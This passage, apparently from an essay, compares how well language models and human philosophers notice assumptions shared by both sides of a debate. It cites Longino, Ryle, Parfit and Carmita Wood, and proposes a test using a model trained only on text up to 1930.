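Before the test it was 10%, so she has learned something, but she would usually be wrong to give up the assumption on this evidence alone. This fits Longino's advice that when critics show an assumption is optional, the community needn't abandon it but should be less sure of it.

It also helps to ask who shares the assumption. If writers in Classical Chinese and in modern English both rely on it, it is less likely to be an accident of what is on the web. But wide agreement doesn't prove the assumption is true, since many ancient societies that had little contact with one another accepted slavery.

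### Philosophers share these framings too

The models learned most of these framings from philosophers. Descartes and his opponents made the mistake Ryle describes, if it was one, and Longino was writing about human scientists. So a fair test is whether models notice shared assumptions as well as philosophers do.

John Locke began the modern debate about personal identity in the 1690s, but Parfit didn't publish his argument until 1971. Philosophers were also slow to look outside their own tradition. Parfit remarked that the Buddha would have agreed with his view that a person is nothing over and above a body and a series of connected experiences. That idea was more than two thousand years old, but most of the philosophers who argued about Locke had never considered it. Models are trained on Buddhist texts in translation, and on much else that most English-speaking philosophers haven't read,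 so they may have an advantage on this point.

People have an advantage over models because they have experiences that models lack. Carmita Wood and the women who met to discuss her case found a missing concept by comparing their experiences at work. A model could have helped them choose a name for it, but it would have had no working life to compare with theirs. Human writers also offered a wider range of arguments than models did in the newspaper debates, and there are thousands of philosophers but only a few leading models.

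Models trained only on text up to a certain date could make the comparison more exact. Levine and colleagues quote a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers could run a similar test in philosophy by giving a model trained on text up to 1930 the quarrel between materialists and idealists, asking what the two sides share, and checking whether its answer resembles the diagnosis Ryle published in 1949. Today's models of this kind are probably too weak for the test, and the researchers would have to make sure that no later philosophy had slipped into the training text. Asking the model to look for a shared assumption would also give it a hint that philosophers before Ryle didn't have.
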